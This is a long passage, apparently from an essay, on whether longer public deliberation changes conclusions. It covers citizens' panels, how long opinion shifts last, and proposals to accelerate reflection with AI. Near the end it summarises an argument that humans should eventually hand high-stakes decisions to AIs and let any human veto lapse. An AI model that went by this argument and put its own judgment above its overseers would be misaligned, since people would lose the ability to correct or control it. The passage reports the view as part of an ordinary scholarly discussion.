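The topics differed too. The five-day panels considered prison sentences, marijuana dispensaries, corporate tax and a private casino. The shorter ones considered genetically modified crops, pensions, rent control and several other subjects. People may hold weaker opinions about casinos than about their rent. With only four long panels, one or two topics on which people held weak opinions could produce most of the difference.

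One result went against the researchers' predictions. Members who thought the analysis was more rigorous changed their minds slightly less than others in the short panels, but more in the long panels. The researchers suggest that there may be a turning point between the fourth and fifth days, because people who feel rushed resist changing their opinions. That is possible, but an unexpected pattern in so few panels is not enough reason to add a fifth day without another study.

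Even if the extra time did change more minds, we can't tell whether it changed the verdict, because the researchers measured how far people moved but not in which direction. The six extra people in a panel of 20 could all have moved towards supporting the proposal, or three could have moved each way.

The comparison also concerns shortening, because the five-day panels spent more hours on the question and neither version gave members weeks at home between meetings. It offers some evidence that cutting a day and a half of work reduces opinion change, but no evidence about fitting the same work into fewer weeks.

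### Whether longer forums produce better reasoning

Niemeyer and colleagues tested duration against a more demanding outcome than movement. Their Deliberative Reason Index, mentioned in the previous section, measures how well people's conclusions fit their reasons across a group. They calculate it as follows:

1. Each member sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". The Queensland jury in the previous section was considering a road through the Daintree rainforest, and one of its statements was that World Heritage areas should have no development.
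2. Each member ranks a handful of policy options, such as surfacing the road, leaving it as a track or closing it.
3. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate two correlations. One (r_c) shows how similarly the two people sorted the statements, and the other (r_p) how similarly they ranked the options. A correlation of 1 means identical answers and −1 means opposite ones.
4. They measure how far the pair is from having two equal correlations:

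$$\text{distance} = \frac{|r_c - r_p|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

5. They combine the distances for all pairs into a group score, where smaller distances give a higher score. Random answers score about 0, and most real groups score between 0 and 1.

Suppose Nadia's and Owen's views correlate at 0.8 on statements about the congestion charge, but at −0.2 on what the city should do. They share most of their concerns but want different policies, so their distance is large, at 0.71. If a discussion raises the second correlation to 0.7, the distance falls to 0.07. But two people with a correlation of −0.3 on both have a distance of zero, because they disagree as much about the policy as about the reasons. A group can therefore score well without reaching a consensus.

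Niemeyer and colleagues expected longer forums to raise the index more, since members would have more time to take in information and work through one another's arguments. They found no sign of this. In their statistical model, each extra day was associated with a score 0.070 lower, with a standard error of 0.064. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.20 to +0.06, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with a useful benefit. A gain of 0.06 a day would be useful because attending a forum of any length raised the index by only about 0.12.

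The data could hardly settle the question, because 17 of the 19 forums lasted three to four days. This table groups their published scores by length.

| Length in days | Forums | Average change in index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.13 | |
| 2 | 1 | −0.05 | |
| 3 | 10 | +0.16 | −0.13 to +0.33 |
| 3.5 | 2 | +0.09 | +0.08 to +0.09 |
| 4 | 5 | +0.19 | −0.07 to +0.56 |

The four-day forums have the highest average only because of the Queensland jury, whose score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Without it, their average would be about 0.10. The one-day forum, about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, did nearly as well as the average three-day forum, although the researchers had usable surveys from only 41 of its 165 participants.

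The model's negative coefficient for duration may also be misleading. The model includes scores from both before and after each forum but has only one term for duration, so that term partly reflects groups' starting scores. Groups in the four-day forums started at 0.20 on average, and those in the three-day forums at 0.33. A longer forum could therefore look worse in the model even if its members improved just as much.

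In the same model, group building had the largest effect of any design feature. In its stronger forms, members work out their own rules for the discussion before they start on the topic. The effect was smaller in the cleanest comparison, where two forums in Uppsala, Sweden, discussed the same question for three days each. In one, the organisers briefed members on how to deliberate, and the index rose by 0.19. In the other, members developed their own rules and had some mindfulness training, and it rose by 0.24. The index fell by 0.12 in a control group that only filled in the surveys, so most of the benefit came from a standard forum.

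Length might still matter in combination with other features. To examine this, Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss forums on climate protection to the original 19. They sorted the forums by their features and looked for combinations that consistently went with large improvements.

In one successful combination, ordinary citizens met for at least three days, with strong group building, no vote and little direct influence on policy. Veri and Niemeyer conclude that extra time helps only when organisers also build up the group. They found little or no improvement at short events with a vote, little influence on policy and no group building. Their example is the two-day forum in Valsamoggia, Italy, where an improvised vote pushed members into defending fixed positions.

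These conclusions go beyond the evidence from the forums. Neither of the two short forums among the original 19 had strong group building, so they can't show whether a short forum with strong group building would fail. Valsamoggia may have gone badly because of the vote, regardless of the forum's length. The other successful combination did not depend on length. In it, ordinary citizens dealt with a fairly simple issue and had real influence over the decision, as in the one-day forum on the Fremantle bridge.

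If an organiser has only two days, this evidence gives some support for keeping the group-building activities and dropping the vote, but much less for the claim that two days are too few.

### Trials, short events and juries

Pooling more research doesn't yet answer the question. Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs combined 100 studies published between 1980 and 2020 and found that mini-publics change participants' opinions on policy and improve their knowledge and reasoning skills. But they mainly compared mini-publics with other forms of public participation and with referendums, so their findings don't show what a second weekend would add.

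Two days of deliberation are enough for some effects. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* reports a natural experiment in Lisbon, which chose the members of its citizens' assembly at random. After two full-day sessions, half the length that the OECD recommends, members knew more about politics, attached more importance to the issues they had discussed, and had a stronger sense that government responds to citizens. They did not trust institutions more or better recognise how difficult it is to make policy. A longer assembly might have changed those attitudes too, but the experiment did not test one.

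Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015) came much closer to the experiment the city would need in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*. They randomly assigned Americans to one of four deliberation methods, which varied in length, or to a control group that only read the materials. The trial had 76 groups in four parts of the country. According to the American Institutes for Research, its 1,338 participants considered whether patients and doctors should be free to make any treatment decision, regardless of the evidence on whether the treatment works.

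Random assignment removes the self-selection that affects every other comparison in this section. But the four methods also differed in how participants interacted. If members of a long panel finish with different opinions from members of a short one, the extra hours or the format may be responsible. Separating these effects would have required a long and a short version of each method.

Trial juries are hard to use as evidence about the effect of deliberation time. Some reach a verdict within an hour and others take weeks, but jurors usually stop when they agree, so the length of the discussion depends on the case. In a hypothetical set of 100 trials, the evidence is strong in 60, and those juries take two hours and convict 54 defendants. The evidence is weak in the other 40, and those juries take two days and convict 20. The conviction rate is 90% after short discussions and 50% after long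 ones, even if no jury would have changed its verdict with more time or less.

Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2010) studied whether jury service led jurors to vote more often in later elections. The effect depended on the quality of the deliberation but not on its length. This is a reason to doubt that longer deliberation has much value in itself, at least for civic habits, but it leaves open whether length affects verdicts.

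### Who can come and who stays

A fifth consecutive day evidently did not exhaust members of the Citizens' Initiative Review's five-day panels or drive them away. They were at least as satisfied as members of the shorter panels and rated their discussions at least as highly. Almost everyone in both kinds of panel completed the survey at the end of every day.

Spreading meetings over months gives people more opportunities to leave. Few members left Climate Assembly UK, but even small losses can matter if the people who leave have similar opinions. Suppose 52 of an assembly's 100 members oppose a congestion charge and 48 support it. If six opponents stop coming, the assembly will approve the charge by 48 to 46, although nobody has changed their mind.

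In one of the forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, the strongest climate sceptics walked out when they realised that their views would not prevail, and the group's reasoning score improved after they left. Researchers comparing long and short processes should therefore check the starting opinions of those who left. Otherwise they may attribute a change to the extra weeks when it happened because people on one side of the argument had gone.

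Far more people never reply to the invitation or turn it down, as happened with the climate assembly. Length is one thing they have to consider, and pay may make up for some of the burden. In the 172 events for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found data on pay and expenses, participants received payment in 44% and no compensation of any kind in 43%. They cite research suggesting that payment brings in more young people and people on low incomes, who otherwise tend to stay away. If a city adds two days but cannot afford to pay participants for them, it may get a more thorough discussion among a less representative group.

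Holding fewer meeting days also saves limited calendar time, because preparation takes weeks. Among the events with data on preparation, almost half needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting, and nearly all needed at least five. Reducing an assembly from four days to two would save money and take less of its members' time, but the city would still have to recruit people, find speakers and write the briefings.

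An assembly's schedule affects who can attend, as does its total length. Five consecutive days exclude people who can't take a week off work, while four weekends exclude people who work at weekends or have no childcare. Selecting members by age, region and income won't fully correct for this, because people who match on all three can have very different amounts of free time. A night-shift nurse who drives to the hospital might manage one weekend but not four, so the longer assembly on the congestion charge would exclude her.

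## What happens to opinions after deliberation ends

Participants in a deliberative poll answer the last question on Sunday afternoon, within hours of the last discussion. If the city spread its sessions over four weekends, residents would also give their final answers right after a session, but they would have had three months to absorb or forget what they heard at the first one. Whether the two schedules produce the same conclusions depends partly on what happens to new opinions after people go home.

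Researchers know much less about what happens after deliberative events than about the events themselves. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet (2023) systematically reviewed 60 studies of the longer-run effects of mini-publics on participants and their effects on people who never took part. They found some consistent signs of lasting effects on participants but considered the evidence for most effects tentative.

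### Why some opinions last

Psychologists call an opinion strong if it lasts, resists attack and guides behavior. Careful thought is one source of strength. Someone who has worked through the arguments for a view tends to keep it longer than someone who adopted it because the speaker seemed trustworthy. Both leading theories of persuasion include this claim, according to *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004).

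People can keep an opinion after forgetting what led them to it. In the studies that Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, people's memory of a message from a trusted source fell by about 0.70 standard deviations between the first test and a later one, while their agreement with it fell by only 0.21. So three months after an assembly, a resident who took part may still support a congestion charge but have trouble defending it to a neighbour who objects.

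Certainty also usually helps an opinion last, although Siev and Petty (2026), in *Attitude strength and consumer behavior*, note that this relationship sometimes reverses. Even a strongly held opinion can be fragile if the person holding it has never had to defend it. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, describe classic research in which people strongly endorsed truisms, such as the benefit of brushing your teeth every day, but gave way easily when someone argued against them. By this reasoning, an opinion that has survived a weekend of objections should last longer than one that a resident formed alone from a leaflet.

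Repetition also strengthens opinions, even without new thought. Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment in which some people rated a set of puzzles once, while others copied their ratings onto two more forms. The second group's opinions later came to mind faster, and opinions that come to mind quickly tend to last. Reminders can also help people retain what they have learned. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes an experiment on a message that warned people about misleading claims on climate science. Some read it again after ten days, to test whether this would keep its effect from fading by day 30. As the title indicates, boosters aimed at memory made people's resistance last longer.

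Other people also affect whether a change of opinion lasts. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb followed women who had become more liberal as students at Bennington College in Vermont in the 1930s. Most were still liberal some 25 years later, and Newcomb thought this was partly because they had chosen husbands and friends who agreed with them. Members of a mini-public, by contrast, spend a few days with a dozen strangers and then return to the family, colleagues and news sources they had before.

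Some memories may consolidate overnight, but research suggests that whether an attitude lasts depends more on what people do with it than on how long they wait. That would support shorter deliberation, because an organiser can have people practise defending their views during a short event and send reminders afterwards.

But an opinion can last without being right. In another experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe, researchers gave people false feedback that their attitudes rested on either morality or tradition. The attitudes of those told "morality" better predicted what they intended to do, although nobody had given them a better reason for their view. A high retention rate therefore suggests that an opinion has settled, but it is only weak evidence that the deliberation was good.

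### When a discredited argument comes back

Some arguments become more persuasive with time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had shifted their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people first discount a message because they distrust its source, and later remember the message but not why they discounted it.

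Suppose a resident hears a good argument against the congestion charge and then learns that a car-park company paid the speaker. On its own, the argument would have moved the resident two points against the charge, but the news about the payment cancels it out exactly. If the argument loses 10% of its remaining force each week and the distrust loses 40%, the net shift after t weeks is

$$2 \times (0.9^t - 0.6^t)$$

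The lobbyist's argument does not shift the resident's opinion at first, so it has no effect on a vote cast that day. After four weeks the shift is about 1.05 points, and a resident who votes then is half persuaded. By twelve weeks the shift has shrunk to 0.56 points because the resident is forgetting the argument as well.

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues proposed this version of the theory in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (1988), where they also called the effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets to find out when it occurs. On average, agreement with messages that people had a reason to distrust rose slightly (d = 0.08), but the opinions of people who had received no message rose by the same amount. The average effect was therefore only relative, in that trusted messages lost influence over time and distrusted ones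 did not.

The effect was larger when people learned the reason for distrust after the message and were able and motivated to think about what it said. It was 0.24 when they had read or heard the message more than once, 0.26 when the subject mattered to them personally, and 0.25 when they already knew a lot about it. When they learned the reason for distrust first, the effect was close to zero in all three cases. People who know in advance that a speaker is unreliable may not listen closely enough to remember the argument.

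How long people waited made no detectable difference. The average wait was under three weeks, though, so this is weak evidence about gaps of several months. Nearly all the participants were students, and the typical group had only 27 people, too few to detect an effect of this size in a single experiment.

Mini-publics meet the conditions fairly well. Their members are motivated, know the subject by the second day, and often hear an argument before they hear what is wrong with it or who paid for it. A d of 0.25 is small, but it could matter in a close vote. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, agreement fell slightly if the experimenters reminded people of the untrustworthy source just before the later survey, and rose slightly if they did not, though either change could be due to chance. As a remedy, an assembly that meets over several months could review who said what, and on whose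 behalf, before its final vote, which would probably take little effort.

### America in One Room, ten months later

America in One Room, held over a weekend in Dallas in September 2019, has the fullest follow-up of any deliberative poll. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the 523 participants and a control group of 844 before and after the event, then again in July 2020, in October 2020 and after the presidential election that November.

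Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 to 10. The researchers classed 26 as extremely partisan, meaning that at least 15% of Democrats were at one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans were at the other, and most members of each party who took a side leaned toward their party's end. On 20 of the 26, the parties moved significantly closer together over the weekend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same event, also counted cases where both parties ended up on the same side of an issue, even if the gap between them had grown.

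Some of the shifts were very large. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%. Participants with the strongest policy beliefs also felt more warmly toward the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Republicans in this group rated Democrats at 5 before the weekend and 29 after it, while Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from 8 to 24.

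To follow these opinions over time, Fishkin and colleagues averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score, from 0 for most liberal to 10 for most conservative. Over the weekend, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four topics. By July 2020, they had gone much of the way back. Their scores still differed from those of the previous September, but the comparison that matters also takes account of the control group:

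$$\text{lasting effect} = (P_{\text{later}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{later}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

P is the participants' average and C is the controls'. In an invented example, participants start at 5.0, fall to 4.4 over the weekend and are at 4.8 in July, while controls drift from 5.0 to 4.9. Participants end 0.2 below where they started, but half of that drop would have happened without the weekend, and the remaining 0.1 could easily be due to chance. In the real data, the effects on policy views appeared to "wash out" in this comparison. A small effect may have survived undetected, but not one as large as the shifts in September. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also mostly disappeared.

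Participants and controls did differ on voting. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 among controls. About 91% of participants intended to vote, compared with 86% of controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than controls and were more likely to think that their political opinions were worth listening to. By July, they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This difference was absent right after the weekend, so participants must have picked up the knowledge by themselves. A survey on the last afternoon would have missed this gain in knowledge and recorded shifts in policy views that later faded.

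The 28-point lead probably overstates the weekend's effect. It is a raw comparison between people who agreed to spend a long weekend deliberating in Dallas and controls who only filled in questionnaires, so some of the gap may already have existed in 2019. The researchers used the controls' characteristics and opinions in 2019 to model how they would vote, then applied the model to the participants. It predicted most participants' votes well but underestimated support for Biden, mainly among people with policy scores between 3 and 5, so any votes the weekend changed were probably in this group. These people leaned slightly to the left and had tended to be less engaged in politics.

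The explanation for the changed votes is also incomplete. A lead 24 points larger means roughly 12 points more support for Biden. Fishkin and colleagues estimate that the weekend's shift in policy views raised the chance of voting for Biden by about 2 points across the whole sample, and by about 6 in the middle group. It is odd that this shift would affect votes a year later, when most of it had disappeared. They answer that the size of the shift reflects how deeply someone engaged with the deliberation, and that the engagement lasted. The pandemic is an unlikely explanation, because participants and controls with similar policy views judged the government's response to it in much the same way.

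### Calculating retention

A later poll in the same series asked about voting rights and electoral reform. More than 500 people deliberated online, and the organisers surveyed them again about three months afterwards. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* gives the percentages at each stage, from which we can work out retention:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{later} - \text{before}}{\text{after} - \text{before}}$$

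Support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions when they leave prison rose from 50% to 65% and then fell back to 58%. Participants as a group therefore kept 8 of the 15 points, or 53%. (The same calculation works for opinions that people change after talking to an AI system.)

| Opinion | Before | After | Three months later | Change kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% | 10 of 23 points (43%) |
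| Restore voting rights after prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Everyone who wants to vote should be able to | 75% | 92% | 85% | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Ranked-choice voting better reflects the public's views | 43% | 56% | 51% | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65% | 75% | 74% | 9 of 10 (90%) |
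| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Keep the current single-member districts | 46% | 40% | 39% | 7 of 6 (117%) |

The three largest shifts lost about half their size, while the three smallest lost nothing. Modest changes of mind may therefore last longer, but the figures for small shifts are unreliable. In a sample of about 500, a measured shift of five points could really be three or seven, which would greatly change the retention rate.

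Some groups also kept more of their change in opinion than others. Republican opposition to partisan challenges rose from 31% to 63% and was still at 59% three months later, so Republicans kept 28 of their 32 points. Participants overall kept only 10 of 23 points, so the other participants must have returned to roughly where they started.

All of these rates are probably higher than the true average for the event, because the organisers chose which results to report. Every policy change they describe was still statistically significant against the control group after three months. A proposal whose support rose by 15 points and then fell all the way back would have been left out.

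It is tempting to conclude that online deliberation about elections lasts and face-to-face deliberation about immigration doesn't. But the two polls differed in topic, format and interval all at once, and the interval alone could explain the contrast. If a group loses the same share of its opinion change every month and has 53% left after three months, it will have

$$0.53^{10/3} \approx 0.12$$

or 12% left after ten. A 15-point shift would be down to less than two points, which a poll of this size could not tell apart from zero. Alternatively, opinions may drop at first and then level off, in which case the 8 points would still be there after ten months. One follow-up survey can't distinguish these two patterns, so the organisers would need to ask the same people at least once more.

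More evidence may come from America in One Room: The Youth Vote, held in July 2024. Close Up Foundation (2024), which helped run it, reports a sample of 430 first-time voters. The organisers surveyed them again before and after that November's election. Siu's conference abstract for *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* reports "some persistent opinion changes" and a greater likelihood of voting, but gives no percentages from which to calculate retention.

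### Two readings of reversion

Suppose the city's residents back the congestion charge by 60 to 40 on Sunday and are evenly split by the following summer. One explanation is that they never really settled on the Sunday view and returned to their usual opinions after the deliberation ended. They had spent three days in an unusual setting, with the arguments fresh in their minds and opponents they found likeable. The participants in the South Korean nuclear poll who stressed compensation just after hearing a speech about it may be an example.

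On the other reading, the residents' judgment on Sunday was sound but faded once they returned to ordinary life. They forgot the traffic forecasts and remembered only that they had found them convincing, and their friends had never seen the forecasts. Fishkin and colleagues favour a similar explanation for 2019, noting that memories fade and that people return to their usual social networks and media habits. The participants also went home to an exceptionally hostile election campaign.

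The same survey results fit both readings, but an experiment could help separate them. After ten months, the organisers would invite half the participants to a two-hour refresher with the original briefing and a summary of each side's best arguments. Some of the controls, who had not seen this material before, would attend the same session. If former participants returned to their September opinions, and moved much further than the controls did, they had kept the judgment and only forgotten the reasons for it. If the refresher did not change their opinions, the September opinion probably came more from the setting than from the arguments.

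People may also have changed their minds for good reasons. A lot happened between September 2019 and July 2020, including a pandemic that directly affected health care and the economy. But it would be a coincidence if new information so often moved people back towards their original opinions.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that reversion doesn't matter for the main purpose of a deliberative poll. A government that consults the public wants to know what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. It can act on that answer whatever the participants think a year later. Similarly, courts don't ask jurors to confirm their verdict later. Fishkin and colleagues concede that reversion is a problem for anyone who hopes deliberation will make society as a whole more deliberative.

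The reply works if the second reading is right. If the first is right, freshness is part of the problem, because the government would be acting on a mood. The reply also has a practical difficulty under either reading, because a jury's verdict ends the matter, while residents have to live with a congestion charge for years and can vote out the council that introduced it.

Reversion gives a specific reason to expect the city's two schedules to produce different conclusions. Residents on the long weekend would vote when the effect of deliberation was strongest. Those on the four-weekend schedule would drift back somewhat during each month at home and then move again at the next session. Their final vote would reflect whatever had survived three rounds of arguments with friends and family, plus the fresh effect of the last weekend. The slower schedule is better if the first reading is right,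 because it filters out opinions that depend on the setting, but if the second is right, good judgments could erode during each of the three months at home.

### Minds that settle early

Some opinions hardly change. Erber, Hodges and Wilson cite a study in which the political attitudes of civil rights workers changed little over 20 years. Most people are less committed, and their survey answers fluctuate. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey developed a way to tell whether a changed answer reflects a lasting change of mind.

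The test needs three surveys of the same people. Suppose a resident rates the congestion charge at 3 in the first survey and 7 in the second, two years later. What will they say in the third? If people update their opinions and keep the new ones, the best guess is 7, and the old answer of 3 is irrelevant. If people have a settled view and their answers fluctuate around it, the 3 and the 7 are equally good clues to that view, and the best guess is 5. In a simplified form, the prediction is

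$$\hat{y}_3 = \varphi\, y_2 + (1 - \varphi)\, y_1$$

where y₁ and y₂ are the first two answers. A φ of 1 means that people update, and a φ of 0.5 means that they fluctuate around a settled view.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same people three times between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed, but they fit the idea that people have settled views better than the idea that people keep updating them. Most of the change between one survey and the next was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

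The reversion after America in One Room looks much like this pattern, except that the temporary change came from a weekend's deliberation rather than random fluctuation. But Kiley and Vaisey studied people in their normal lives, where few ever spend three days examining the arguments on both sides of a question. Their results show how rarely adults change their minds for good under ordinary conditions, not how often they would if they deliberated regularly.

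If individuals rarely change, how do whole societies? Part of the answer is cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Suppose 40% of a city's adults support a congestion charge, and 70% of each new generation does. Nobody ever changes their mind. After ten years, when newcomers make up a fifth of the adult population, support is

$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 46\%$$

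When they make up half, it is 55%. The city has reversed its verdict over a few decades although no resident has reconsidered anything.

Replacement does not explain every change in public opinion. Fishkin and colleagues mention same-sex marriage as an issue on which American opinion shifted quickly, and Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change to be more common on high-profile issues like this one. But where opinion changes mostly through replacement, the decades it takes are not deliberation time. Today's residents could spend 25 years' worth of evenings discussing the charge and still not reach the conclusion that their successors will hold. This complicates any attempt to speed up moral progress by speeding up reflection. It also complicates proposals for a "long reflection", in which humanity would take a very long time to work out its values, because their proponents would have to say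 whose reflection counts. The later view isn't necessarily wiser, either. Young people may support the charge because they weighed the arguments before their opinions set, but they may also support it because few of them own cars.

The physicist Max Planck complained that new scientific ideas win only when their opponents die, although scientists' evidence and training should make them easier to persuade by argument. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim. It compared the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active in research with the fields of similar scientists who lived on. After a leading scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field. Other scientists published more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely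 to become highly cited.

The study measured publications, so it doesn't show that anybody changed their mind or that the new ideas were closer to the truth. It does suggest that outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive. If so, the field spent the years before the leader's death mostly waiting, and it could have moved sooner if someone had funded the outsiders and published their work. If a slow process leaves such barriers in place, it has little advantage over a faster one that removes them.

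### Learning by living with a decision

In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that societies learn morally through practice as well as argument. Her main example is Britain's abolition of slavery. She argues that powerful people tend to reason in their own favour, and that further reasoning among themselves does little to correct this. Change came when enslaved people and their allies challenged slavery openly and forced others to take their claims seriously. Anderson also borrows John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living", in which a society organises its life around a moral principle and finds out whether people can live with the results.

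On this view, what a deliberation leaves out matters more than how long it lasts. If planters had deliberated about slavery for another 50 years without hearing from anyone they had enslaved, the extra time would have helped very little. Even a weekend event can let participants hear from the people a policy affects. Experiments with new rules are harder to compress, because observing how people live under a rule for five years takes at least five years.

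Stockholm, for example, tried out a congestion charge for seven months in 2006. Most residents had opposed it beforehand, but a narrow majority in the city then voted to keep it. Perhaps they learned something that no briefing could have taught them, such as how much quieter the streets would be. Or they may just have got used to paying. We can't tell which from a trial like this, and people adapt to bad arrangements as well as good ones.

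Once one city has run the experiment, others don't have to wait as long. Their residents can read in an afternoon how traffic and public opinion changed during Stockholm's seven months, and question people who drove there before and after. They would still have to guess whether their own streets and habits are similar enough to expect similar results.

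## Proposals to speed up reflection with AI, and what they assume

AI-accelerated reflection means using AI to reach, in less time, the judgments that people would reach through longer deliberation, even if nobody carries out the longer deliberation. This is more ambitious than learning from another city's congestion charge, and its supporters mostly have bigger questions in mind, such as what a very powerful AI system should aim for or what humanity should do with the resources of space.

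The proposals differ in who does the thinking. AI could help people deliberate, predict in their place what they would conclude, or reason about right and wrong for itself. Human minds could also run faster as computer programs.

### Predicting what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Yudkowsky, proposes that a very powerful AI should help all of humanity by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that they shared. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters for the proposal, Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

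Yudkowsky uses "thought faster" in two senses. In the first, an AI predicts what a person would conclude after thinking for longer, so that nobody has to spend the time. His example is a person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after an extra week of thinking would see an easier way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. In the second sense, the person thinks smarter, for instance with more neurons. They would then take different steps in their reasoning, and might reach conclusions that no amount of extra time would have led them to.

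Yudkowsky suggests three warning signs for such predictions. *Spread* is high when the AI can't predict what people would decide. *Muddle* is high when people contradict themselves, for example if residents would demand a congestion charge when they didn't have one but resent it when they did. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to people as they are today. The AI should be more cautious as these increase, and need much better evidence to push people towards a particular future than to warn them away from one.

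The phrase about growing up together means the AI must also predict conversations, because people don't form their values "alone in a padded cell". Yudkowsky concedes that social interaction is probably too complex to predict in practice, but thinks individuals probably are too.

A related proposal tries to pin down the reflection more exactly. *Indirect normativity*, according to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a definition of the value U of a possible world w:

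$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ after ideal reflection}$$

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out to define the right-hand side precisely enough for an AI to use. He summarises the method in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*. The method begins with an emulation of a human brain, a computer model detailed enough to think as that person would. The emulated person gets a hypothetical environment with unlimited computing power, and the AI adopts whatever values they eventually decide on. Christiano expects them to start by making the environment pleasant and creating a community to work with, perhaps from copies of themselves.

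The real AI would not have to run any of this, only reason about how it would turn out, much as anyone can tell that the product of two huge even numbers is even without multiplying them. So the people who reflect for centuries are imaginary, and their reflection takes up no real time.

Christiano considered this the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to disaster, but not an adequate solution. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to the proposal, objects that it leaves the difficult part, how to reflect well, to the emulated humans. Christiano later preferred a version in which real people have the space and security to deliberate, and the AI's goal depends on what they would actually conclude.

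### Taking longer, or handing over

The philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill have argued for something close to the opposite of compression. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and only then begin the *long reflection*, in which it works out what kind of future to aim for. In a passage reproduced in *peterbarnett's shortform*, MacAskill relates the long reflection to a newer idea, "viatopia", a state of the world from which people could find their way to an excellent future without yet knowing what it looks like. He compares this to a teenager getting a good education before having any idea what to do with it.

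There may not be time for the long reflection, the slow process that a fast one would have to match. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in about a decade. Societies would have to make decisions in quick succession about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships, claims to resources in space and the treatment of digital minds, and many of them would be hard to reverse.

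MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss "asymmetric acceleration", where some things speed up more than others. The average mini-public in the OECD's data runs 6.6 weeks from first meeting to last. If technology moved ten times as fast and people did not, 66 weeks' worth of developments would happen in that time, and much of the briefing could be out of date by the vote. A seven-month trial like Stockholm's would span nearly six years' worth of developments.

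Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that humans should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs, which could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to keep up with events. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, wants these AIs to study moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, rather than preserve the values people hold today.

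The essay sets conditions for this hand-off. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and have no wish to lock in their current values. They should also have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. For a while, people would make the important decisions with AI advice, but Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want this arrangement to last, because they think a human veto over a wiser AI would be like a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

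| Proposal | Who does the thinking | What happens to slow human deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice | People, with help | It continues, with some steps faster and others changed |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI that predicts people | A prediction replaces it |
| Indirect normativity, as of 2012 | Imaginary emulated people, whose conclusions an AI predicts | It takes place only in theory |
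| Running emulations for real | Human minds on fast computers | It happens at higher speed |
| Hand-off to reflective AIs | AIs | The AIs' own moral reasoning replaces it |
| Long reflection | People | It continues for as long as they need |

### The invariance argument

Why would anyone expect a fast process to reach the same conclusion as a slow one? The simplest reason is an argument with two premises:

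1. The conclusion of a deliberation depends only on the participants' state of mind at the start, the steps they go through, and the inputs they receive at each step.
2. The fast version has the same starting point, steps and inputs as the slow one.
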